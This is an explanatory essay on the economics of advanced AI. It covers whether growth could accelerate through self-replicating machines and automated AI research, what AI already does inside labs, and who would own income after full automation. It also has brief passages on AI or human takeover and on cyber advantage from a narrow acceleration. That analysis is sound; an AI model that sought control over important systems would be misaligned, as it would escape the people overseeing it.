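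One reason is that a system can do well on a test and still be unreliable at a job. According to Jones's slides, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than every person who took the company's two-hour coding exam, but a working programmer also has to find out what a client needs and keep old systems running. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that did well in tests by its maker, the health software company Epic, but much worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found.

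Organisations also take time to change. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor brought modest gains, and the large ones came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of this transition to the 1940s, about 60 years after the first power stations opened.

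Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but can do far more, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is another tool that adds to the power of the people who use it. An AI system gains control over something important only if people give it that control, and businesses have good reason not to rely on systems they can't supervise.

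If they are right, a takeover by AI systems is less likely, but a takeover by people is no less likely, because a small group with much better tools than everyone else could still gain a great deal of power.

Critics doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that many professionals already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. AI can also be delivered over the existing internet, and unlike an electric motor, it might help a firm redesign itself.

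In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told their critics that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also argued that user counts overstate how deeply AI has been adopted, because many people use it only lightly. Later that year, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI surpassing people within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI" (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities), and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They still disagree mainly about how soon such systems could exist and be widely used.

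### Could the weak links give way sooner?

The estimates behind σ come from earlier machines, and AI might replace workers more easily. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the elasticity between labour and AI from their model instead of assuming it. Training a system for a task is a fixed cost, so AI has a larger advantage where there is more of the task to do. A firm that inspects a million parts a year can spread that cost over far more work than a workshop that inspects a thousand. Firms might therefore replace workers much faster once training becomes cheap or one system can serve many firms. But weak links depend on the elasticity between tasks, which could stay low even then. For example, an architect's drawings can't replace bricklaying, however cheap they become.

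Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion, while real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. But firms also had strong reasons to do this in the past, and the historical automation rate already reflects their success. To change the forecast, AI has to make that research more productive than it used to be. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

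Coey also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems whose numbers grow as firms invest in them. Jones and Tonetti could count these as capital. But if a digital worker can learn many jobs, how fast single-purpose machines have improved since 1950 is a poor guide to how fast digital workers will take over tasks.

New firms might also avoid the slow reorganisation that held back electric factories. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets AI run neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because passing the work to a person and back would cost more than the loss in quality. A small improvement in AI can bring a large gain if it joins two chains into one. A company designed around such chains could take customers from slower rivals, so offices may well adopt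 AI faster than factories adopted electricity. The advantage is smaller where the law requires a person's approval or where a step must be done by hand.

Bayesian Investor goes further and expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. These could include tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or negotiating a delicate business deal. Any remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy supply, so human labour would no longer limit growth, even with a low elasticity.

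This is compatible with the weak-link model, in which growth also explodes once machines can do everything. At σ = 0.3, making 99% of the economy free multiplies output by only about seven, but making the last 1% free removes the limit on output. So the forecast depends heavily on whether machines can do the last tasks soon after the others or only decades later.

Earlier machines each did a narrow range of things, which helps explain why automation moved from task to task. A system that can learn almost any task could break this pattern. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show such a break. Bayesian Investor's case is stronger for mental work than for physical work, because its claims about robots extrapolate from rapid progress on computer-based tasks and have direct support from only a few studies of robot dexterity. Even good robots would still need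 factories to build them, along with land, materials and power. These limits could delay an explosion in growth after AI had learned every task, but they would not preserve the need for human work.

Forecasts of extreme growth and forecasts of growth near its past rate both use models far outside the conditions they were designed for. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises this problem about forecasts of extreme growth. A simplification that is harmless within historical experience may determine the result outside it. The same problem applies to a simulation that extends an automation rate from the past 70 years to 2075 and beyond.

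### How long could 2% growth last?

The world economy can't grow by 2% a year for ever. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered 8,200 years of such growth, a shorter time than people have been farming. Output would multiply by 1.02^8,200, or about 10^70. Karnofsky estimates that our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's.

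Output could keep growing long after the use of materials stopped rising, because products can become more valuable without containing more atoms, as when a better medicine replaces an old one. But it is hard to imagine a single atom providing as much value as today's entire world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth at the present rate is temporary, and could end in stagnation, collapse or explosive growth that runs into the same physical limits.

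At 2% a year, output multiplies by about seven in a century and by about 400 million in a thousand years. Growth at that rate until 2100 would make the economy only a little more than four times as large as today's, far below Karnofsky's limit. Faster growth would reach the limit much sooner. At 30% a year, output would multiply by 10^70 in a little over 600 years.

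## What would make growth accelerate sharply?

Growth could rise far above 2% if machines could multiply without needing more workers, or if AI made research much faster. Economists have modelled both mechanisms, which can reinforce each other but depend on different facts and could start years apart.

### Machines that build more machines

An economy gains capital by investing part of its output, and loses capital as machines and buildings wear out. Its capital therefore grows at this rate:

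growth = (savings rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

The savings rate is the fraction of output that goes into new capital. Depreciation is the fraction of existing capital that wears out or goes out of date each year. Suppose a rich country today invests roughly 20% of its output, has capital worth about three years of output, and loses about 5% of that capital each year. Investment then adds about 6.7% to the capital stock each year (20% divided by three), and after depreciation the stock grows by about 1.7%.

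Today a country can't speed up growth for long just by investing more, because people have to operate the new machines, and adding machines without adding workers reduces what each machine produces. Once machines can do every task, new ones don't need people to run them, so output per unit of capital no longer has to fall as capital grows. Investment alone can then keep the economy growing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes machines in such an economy as able to self-replicate.

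With the numbers above, full automation alone would still leave growth at 1.7%. Growth rises only if machines also become cheap compared with what they produce. A machine repays its cost in a year if its output that year, minus the cost of materials and power, is worth as much as the machine. The values in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Savings rate | Time for a machine to repay its cost | Depreciation | Growth |
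|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 years | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1 year | 5% | 15% |
| 35% | 1 year | 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 1 year | 20% | 0% |

At 15% annual growth, the economy would double about every five years. In the last row, machines go out of date so quickly that all investment goes into replacing them.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy that invests 20% of its output in digital workers and ordinary capital. If a digital worker as productive as an average American costs about $15,000, the modeled economy grows by about 30% a year, even without new technology. The $15,000 is what it cost at the time to buy enough hardware to match an estimate of how much computing a human brain does.

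This result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. By the same formula, if a digital worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that depreciation is far below 30%. If depreciation were 20%, the required savings rate would rise from 20% to about a third. The $15,000 pays for computing but not for a robot's body, so it is a better guide to office work than to building houses. On the other hand, they cautiously assume that computing will never get cheaper.

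### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. This makes progress accelerate only if each improvement speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the software becomes twice as efficient. The same computers can now run twice as many AI researchers. But the researchers have already found the easiest improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. If it takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much, the doubling takes 50% longer, and progress slows.

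Economists write this as:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the quality of the software, E is the size of the research workforce, and k is a constant. The number λ reflects how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β reflects how quickly further improvements get harder. When AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

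*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) puts numbers into this formula. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. It averages estimates from three areas of AI research to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

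A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Economists usually assume that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and set λ at 1 or lower. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23, which is still a dramatic acceleration.

The bigger uncertainty is whether r exceeds 1. The central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. Chan and colleagues also explain why the estimates could be biased. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. The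 number of researchers used in these estimates is the number of people who published papers in each area.

### Several loops at once

Besides improving software, AI can help design better chips, which can run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more research of every kind. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields as a network in which progress in one field raises productivity in others. In this model, growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

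Feedback loops can sustain an acceleration together even if each would fade alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler model in which the strengths of the loops add up, and the acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but an economic loop with a strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1.

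Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive whenever its rate keeps rising, even if it is still well below 30%. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so this result is better read as a sign of how strongly the feedback loops reinforce each other than as a forecast.

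Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop is rated least likely to do so but would probably take effect fastest, because developers can use better software almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

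### What could prevent or limit an acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and find that none of them rules it out. They complain that many of the arguments lack numbers, so nobody can tell whether the proposed obstacles would hold growth to 3% or to 30%. But they acknowledge that their own case also stretches economic models well beyond past experience.

Some inputs, such as land, energy and minerals, don't multiply just because people invest more, and tight enough limits on them could stop growth from accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu's model assumes that ideas get harder to find at the rate suggested by studies of the US economy. Growth then keeps accelerating as long as doubling the machines raises output by at least about 60%, because the extra output also pays for new ideas. Land would have to be a severe constraint to push the increase below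 60%.

This answer wrongly treats the limit as equally tight at every size of economy. If nothing can replace electricity, for instance, a shortage of power plants would matter more and more as everything else became plentiful. The shortage would eventually end the acceleration, but perhaps not until the economy was much larger. An economy growing by 30% a year would be about eight times as large after eight years.

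Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this might prevent explosive growth, but think countries would have to cooperate for a long time, since each has a strong incentive to use AI and the cost of training a given system keeps falling. Local opposition is already having some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that at least 20 US data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because Americans objected to them, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That sum is only about 1% of the AI spending that Goldman Sachs expects over five years. Rules about where people may use AI could matter more for GDP. A law requiring a doctor to approve every prescription would slow gains in medicine, but not research inside an AI company.

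Experiments take time as well. The largest training runs, in which a developer builds a new model from data, can last three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) shows that capability can't reach infinity on a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. But even with a minimum of three months per round, capability could rise about a thousandfold in a year if four successive rounds multiplied it by 2, 4, 8 and 16. So slow experiments rule out the singularity in the equations, but they limit a real acceleration only if the gain per round stays modest.

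Computing power for experiments may be a tighter limit. Chan and colleagues report that, based on limited data, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments might be enough if researchers can use them to predict what will work at full size. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power have been inconclusive.

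The remaining objection is that people will still do some of the tasks, which is the weak-link argument applied to research. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Charles Jones of the weak-link model, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If AI instantly finished nine tenths of the work on a project and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only ten times faster.

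Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit, in which AI improves only some parts of a system. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed. Progress would then be fast for a while but stall until AI could improve the other parts too. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. Nobody has yet measured which research tasks will stay hard to automate, so we don't know whether future AI will meet that condition.

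### What AI does in AI laboratories now

AI companies report using AI for much of their own research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

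These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. An engineer who approves ten times as much code may not make ten times as many discoveries. Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic staff said that the company's AI system, Claude, made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, which tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

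Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether AI progress could already keep speeding itself up without more staff or bigger computers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. The result depends on three quantities.

| What decides the result | Rough estimate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How fast algorithms improve compared with research effort | Both triple each year | Poor for models trained since 2024 |
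| How much better algorithms raise capability | About 7 index points per tripling | The best measured of the three |
| How much capability raises research effort | At most about 9% per index point | Almost no direct evidence |

Research effort here combines staff, computing for experiments and AI systems working as researchers. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling, so each tripling in efficiency would have to triple research effort for progress to continue at the same pace without outside help. Over seven index points, research effort would have to grow by about 15% per point.

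The 9% comes from Anthropic's staff survey. AI gave little or no clear benefit in early 2025, but about a year later staff reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic's released models improved by roughly 16 points over that period, so the gain was 9% per point. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by a factor of 1.9, well short of 3. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and programming is only one part of research, so the true average may be lower still. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point.

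On these numbers, the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining, but the inputs are uncertain enough to reverse that result. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from the survey. With a 2.5-fold improvement, it rises to 18%. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones. In a July 2026 METR note, two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

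Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they write that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but is probably getting close. They add that, according to some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. That date assumes that the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every three months or so, as it has since 2024. Even if it does, research might not accelerate, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the extra projects could make up for.

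Forecasters in a 2025 METR study doubted that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would grow much faster by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth would become three times faster, and the median superforecaster gave 8%, but they answered before the reports of 2026. The stronger reason to take an acceleration seriously is that the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold while AI's share of the work is rising quickly. Without better data from the companies, the same evidence fits both a speed-up that soon fades and one that continues.

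### Faster AI without faster growth

Faster progress in AI would not immediately speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. Research on algorithms suits AI because a computer can quickly check whether a change helped. A system could learn to improve its own code very quickly and still be poor at running a building site or calming a frightened patient, where good feedback is slow or hard to get. AI research would then accelerate while GDP growth stayed near 2%.

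Something like this gap already exists. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and today's best systems can complete ones that take hours or days. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

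A narrow acceleration could still affect power greatly. Finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks takes software skill but no new factories, and success would barely show up in GDP. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, and they give cyberspace as an example. AI companies also use their newest systems internally before selling them, so outsiders may not know how far ahead a company is.

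GDP figures would be a late warning. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, during which the US government would publish growth figures for only five or six quarters. Those figures might show a boom in data centre construction, but investor optimism could equally cause one. A company or a government could have held the new systems for years before the rest of the economy reorganised around them.

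## Who would receive the income if machines did all the work?

Full automation could make average income far higher while most people received little of the new income. The arguments below assume that courts keep enforcing property rights and that people, not AI systems, own all the machines, though both assumptions are open to challenge.

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortune. Trammell and Patel think this argument, though wrong about the past, will probably hold in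 the future.

### Why accumulation used to correct itself

When the rich saved more in the past, the number of machines grew faster than the number of workers. Extra machines are less useful without more workers to use them, just as a carpenter gets little use from a third hammer, so the return on each machine fell and wages rose.

Suppose owners of capital receive 40% of income, and the number of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, close to the usual estimates, a machine's earnings relative to a worker's fall to a quarter of what they were. Because there are twice as many machines, capital's total income falls by only half relative to labour's, and the capital share drops from 40% to 25%. With an elasticity of 2, the share rises to about 49%. Piketty's account of the past requires an elasticity above 1, but Trammell and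 Patel cite a review of 77 studies that found little support for one that high in the United States.

When the rich accumulate capital now, they push down their own returns and raise wages. Full automation would end this because extra robots would no longer need extra workers. The rich could then keep accumulating capital, and the share of income going to robot owners would approach 100%.

### How fortunes would pull apart

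The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| Measure | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Most unequal national income on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | About 0.9 or higher |
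| Income after full automation (their illustration) | 0.95 |

If everyone owned the same mix of assets, US income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect income to become more unequal than that because rich and poor own different things. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Companies own the capital that would gain most. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of public shares, and the poorest half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

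Inequality would settle at a level like 0.95 only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses. Otherwise, small differences would compound. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and capital returns 20% a year. One reinvests 60% of the return and the other 50%, so their fortunes grow by 12% and 10% a year. After a century, the first person owns about 86% of their combined wealth, and after two centuries about 97%. The second person still becomes far richer, with a fortune that multiplies almost 14,000 times in the first century.

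The same gap would open if both reinvested equally but one earned more. Rich investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that ordinary savers can't, and private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell sounded less worried about this when he spoke to Patel in June 2026 (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*). He said that private firms were still under a fifth of the market and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier. That would narrow the gap in returns, but not the difference in how much people save.

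In the past, heirs spent old fortunes and new entrepreneurs overtook their families. After full automation, AI systems would do the entrepreneurs' work, and an heir who spent a fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that limit what heirs can spend.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods can raise output quickly. If machines could produce everything without workers, this advantage would disappear. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would have roughly a tenth as much income per person, and the ratio would tend to persist.

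Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the deposits in poor countries. Trammell told Patel that these countries should start buying shares in the world economy now, perhaps through a national investment fund. With returns of 20% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $237,000 in 30 years. But the countries that most need such a fund have the least money to invest, and they would have to buy before share prices fully reflected the boom.

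### What a worker would earn

People could still work after full automation. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, models their wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. In the simplest version of his model, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before full automation, production requires both computers and people. Afterwards, computers can do everything a worker does, so the contributions of computers and people add up. An employer would then pay a worker only as much as it would cost to buy the computing power to do the same job. If the computing power to do a bookkeeper's work cost $15 an hour, the bookkeeper would earn $15 an hour.

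Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone. If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. If Q is nine times H, they receive 10%, and if it is 99 times H, they receive 1%. Total wages are the same in all three cases, and labour's share tends to zero because the rest of income grows.

It could be a long time before machines can do all the work. Restrepo gives rough figures of 10^21 operations a second for the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one person's work. Even with the lowest figure for a person, computing power would have to grow several thousandfold to match billions of people, though it did grow about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007.

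Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages by producing as people did in the past. Individual workers could still lose. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. But when computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, a breakthrough can automate the last task that uses a worker's skill, and that worker's pay drops at once to what it costs to have a machine do the work.

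### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on the goods it gives up least to produce. Similarly, people could leave machines to do what machines do best and trade with the machines' owners.

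Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook ten meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. A machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, and a person gives up only one. While machines are scarce, they write reports and people cook. As machines multiply, reports become plentiful and a meal trades for more of them. Once a meal is worth ten reports, machines do equally well by cooking, so some of them start to cook and the price of a meal stops rising. From then on, a person who cooks earns one meal an hour, which trades for ten reports, however many machines are added.

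The cook has gained from trade, because an hour's work used to get the cook only one meal or one report. But comparative advantage doesn't give the cook a share of any later growth, because it guarantees only that the cook has something worth selling, not that its price will keep up with the economy. Restrepo adds that in trade theory a large enough country makes both goods itself and sets their relative price, as the machines would here.

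The cook's wage could fall even below the minimum of one meal an hour if something other than computing power and labour is scarce. If cooking needs a kitchen, and a machine can make ten meals in the time a person makes one, the kitchen's owner will rent it to whoever runs the machine. The cook may then earn less than before, or nothing. Restrepo accepts that his wage floor fails in this case, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Wages and rents combined would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

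In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) warn that full automation could push wages below what people need to survive. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They still expect most people to be much better off, because people also earn money from investments. The quarter of Americans with no wealth would have to get that income from someone else.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

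In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that easier automation could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. He sees two ways this could happen: machines might be perfect substitutes for people everywhere, which he thinks would make labour worthless, or capital might grow without limit while wages lagged behind.

In Restrepo's model, computers are perfect substitutes for workers, yet people still earn a wage. Their share of income vanishes only because computing power keeps growing, so perfect substitution alone would not eliminate it. The dispute is therefore about whether capital would keep growing.

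Capital grows only while new machines earn enough to cover their loss of value and give savers the return they want. AI hardware loses value fast because newer models replace it. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn more than 33% a year. By Albrecht's reasoning, if returns dropped below that level, capital would stop growing, perhaps when it received 70% or 80% of income.

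A machine that repays its cost in one year easily clears this threshold, while one that takes three years barely reaches it. Nobody knows which payback time better represents a fully automated economy, or whether returns would stay high once land and energy became scarce. But even at Albrecht's stopping point, workers would receive 20% to 30% of income, about half of their present share or less, so inequality could become extreme long before labour's share reached zero.

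### Does it matter who owns the robots?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether ownership would matter if robots could meet everyone's material needs. People today don't judge how well off they are by what food cost in 1700, and their descendants might care just as little about the price of manufactured goods. Thompson suspects much of the worry about inequality in such a world comes from people comparing themselves with others.

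What people consume is a better measure of how well they live than their share of total wealth. A person with a millionth of the average fortune could still have excellent food and medicine if the average were high enough. But even if robots could meet everyone's needs, someone with no savings and a very low wage would still have to buy food or receive it from a government or a donor. The rich could also outbid everyone else for things that stayed scarce, such as the best beaches. Trammell and Patel add that concentrated ownership of capital would be worrying for political and military reasons, even if it had little effect on incomes.

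### Work that people want from other people

Some buyers may want a person to provide a good or service even when a machine could provide it equally well. Trammell's follow-up essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and gives the example of a concert, which for part of its audience has to involve human performers. Trammell concedes that it is "too quick" to assume that robots would out-earn people merely because they could do everything and outnumbered them.

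In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a service is part of its value, as with teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people grew richer, and they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research that attributes more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to falling prices.

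He also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% when bidders thought a human had made it, but by only 21% when they thought AI had helped make it. This suggests that people think of AI's work as something anyone could copy. The experiment is weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where patients and parents care a great deal about results.

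Restrepo doubts that human contact is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available. He thinks that with enough computing power it could make up for not being human, so the cost of that computing power would still cap a human therapist's wage. The cap would not apply to work for any patients who would refuse an AI therapist, however good it was.

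Imas claims that labour's share would stay well above zero, but not that it would stay at its current level. Trammell replies that Imas's evidence compares rich and poor people who can buy the same products, whereas technological progress also creates new ones. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, phones and films, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

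The saving habits of the rich could affect labour's share of income even more than their tastes do. Someone who saves 60% of their income and spends a quarter of the rest on human services passes on 10% of their income as pay, but this falls to 2.5% if they save 90%. The heaviest savers would come to own most of the wealth, so their choices would increasingly determine labour's share. Imas told Patel that most people eventually have enough and start spending, as the industrialists who built libraries did. He had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions could end up with most of the wealth. He also said economists lack basic data on how much extra people would pay to be served by a human.

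### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. In the earlier example, capital returns 20% a year and owners reinvest 60% of that, so the economy grows by 12%. If a tax takes a quarter of the return, the government gives the money to people who spend it, and owners still reinvest 60% of the rest, growth drops to 9%. After 50 years, the economy is about a quarter as large as it would have been without the tax. But it is still 74 times its original size, and the tax brings in over 18 times the economy's original income each year.

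Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of the cost of the tax. If savers insist on a 3% return after tax, they will invest less until capital becomes scarce enough to earn 3% again. Workers will then have less equipment and earn lower wages. An international agreement can't prevent this, because people can escape the tax by spending their money instead of saving it.

This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily while production still needs both workers and machines, but it weakens as automation nears completion. In the final state of Restrepo's model, a worker's wage no longer depends on how much computing power the economy has, so having less of it would slow growth without cutting wages. The best tax could therefore change during the transition.

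A flat tax on consumption would not penalise saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or $120 next year. A 25% tax on investment income cuts the reward for waiting from $20 to $15. If a consumption tax takes a fifth of all spending, the choice is between $80 of goods now and $96 next year, so waiting still buys 20% more. The government could divide the revenue equally among everyone. But people who spent little would pay little tax, and their share of the wealth would keep growing.

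| Tax | Main advantage | Main weakness | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, with rates that rise with wealth | Spreads ownership as well as income | Slows growth and sends investment abroad | Reliable valuations and agreements with other countries |
| Large inheritances | Discourages saving less, since many bequests are money people didn't live to spend | Raises little if owners live very long or use trusts | Power to look inside trusts and foundations |
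| Consumption, at a flat rate | Doesn't penalise saving | Lets wealth keep concentrating | Records of spending, including spending abroad |
| Land and natural resources | Owners can't move the land or produce less of it | Can raise only about 5% of income | A way to value land separately from what is on it |

The government also has to choose how to hand out the money. Imas worries that people who live on a monthly payment would depend on whoever held office. Giving everyone shares in companies would make them owners instead, but the government might choose companies that later failed. Either way, officials must be willing to tax the richest people, and future officials must not reverse the policy.

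Capital would also be harder to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. According to Trammell and Patel, with a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. With a 100% return, this takes a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

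Large countries can pressure tax havens today because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American clients. If capital could grow without workers, the haven that attracted the most investment could outgrow all the countries trying to punish it, and might become a military threat to them.

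## Would owners keep their property?

Taxes, trusts and share certificates depend on someone who can enforce them. In February 2026, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that most economic forecasts about advanced AI take that enforcement for granted. Ownership is often just a database record that a state must be able and willing to defend. So a forecaster who assumes that property will be secure also assumes something about who will govern.

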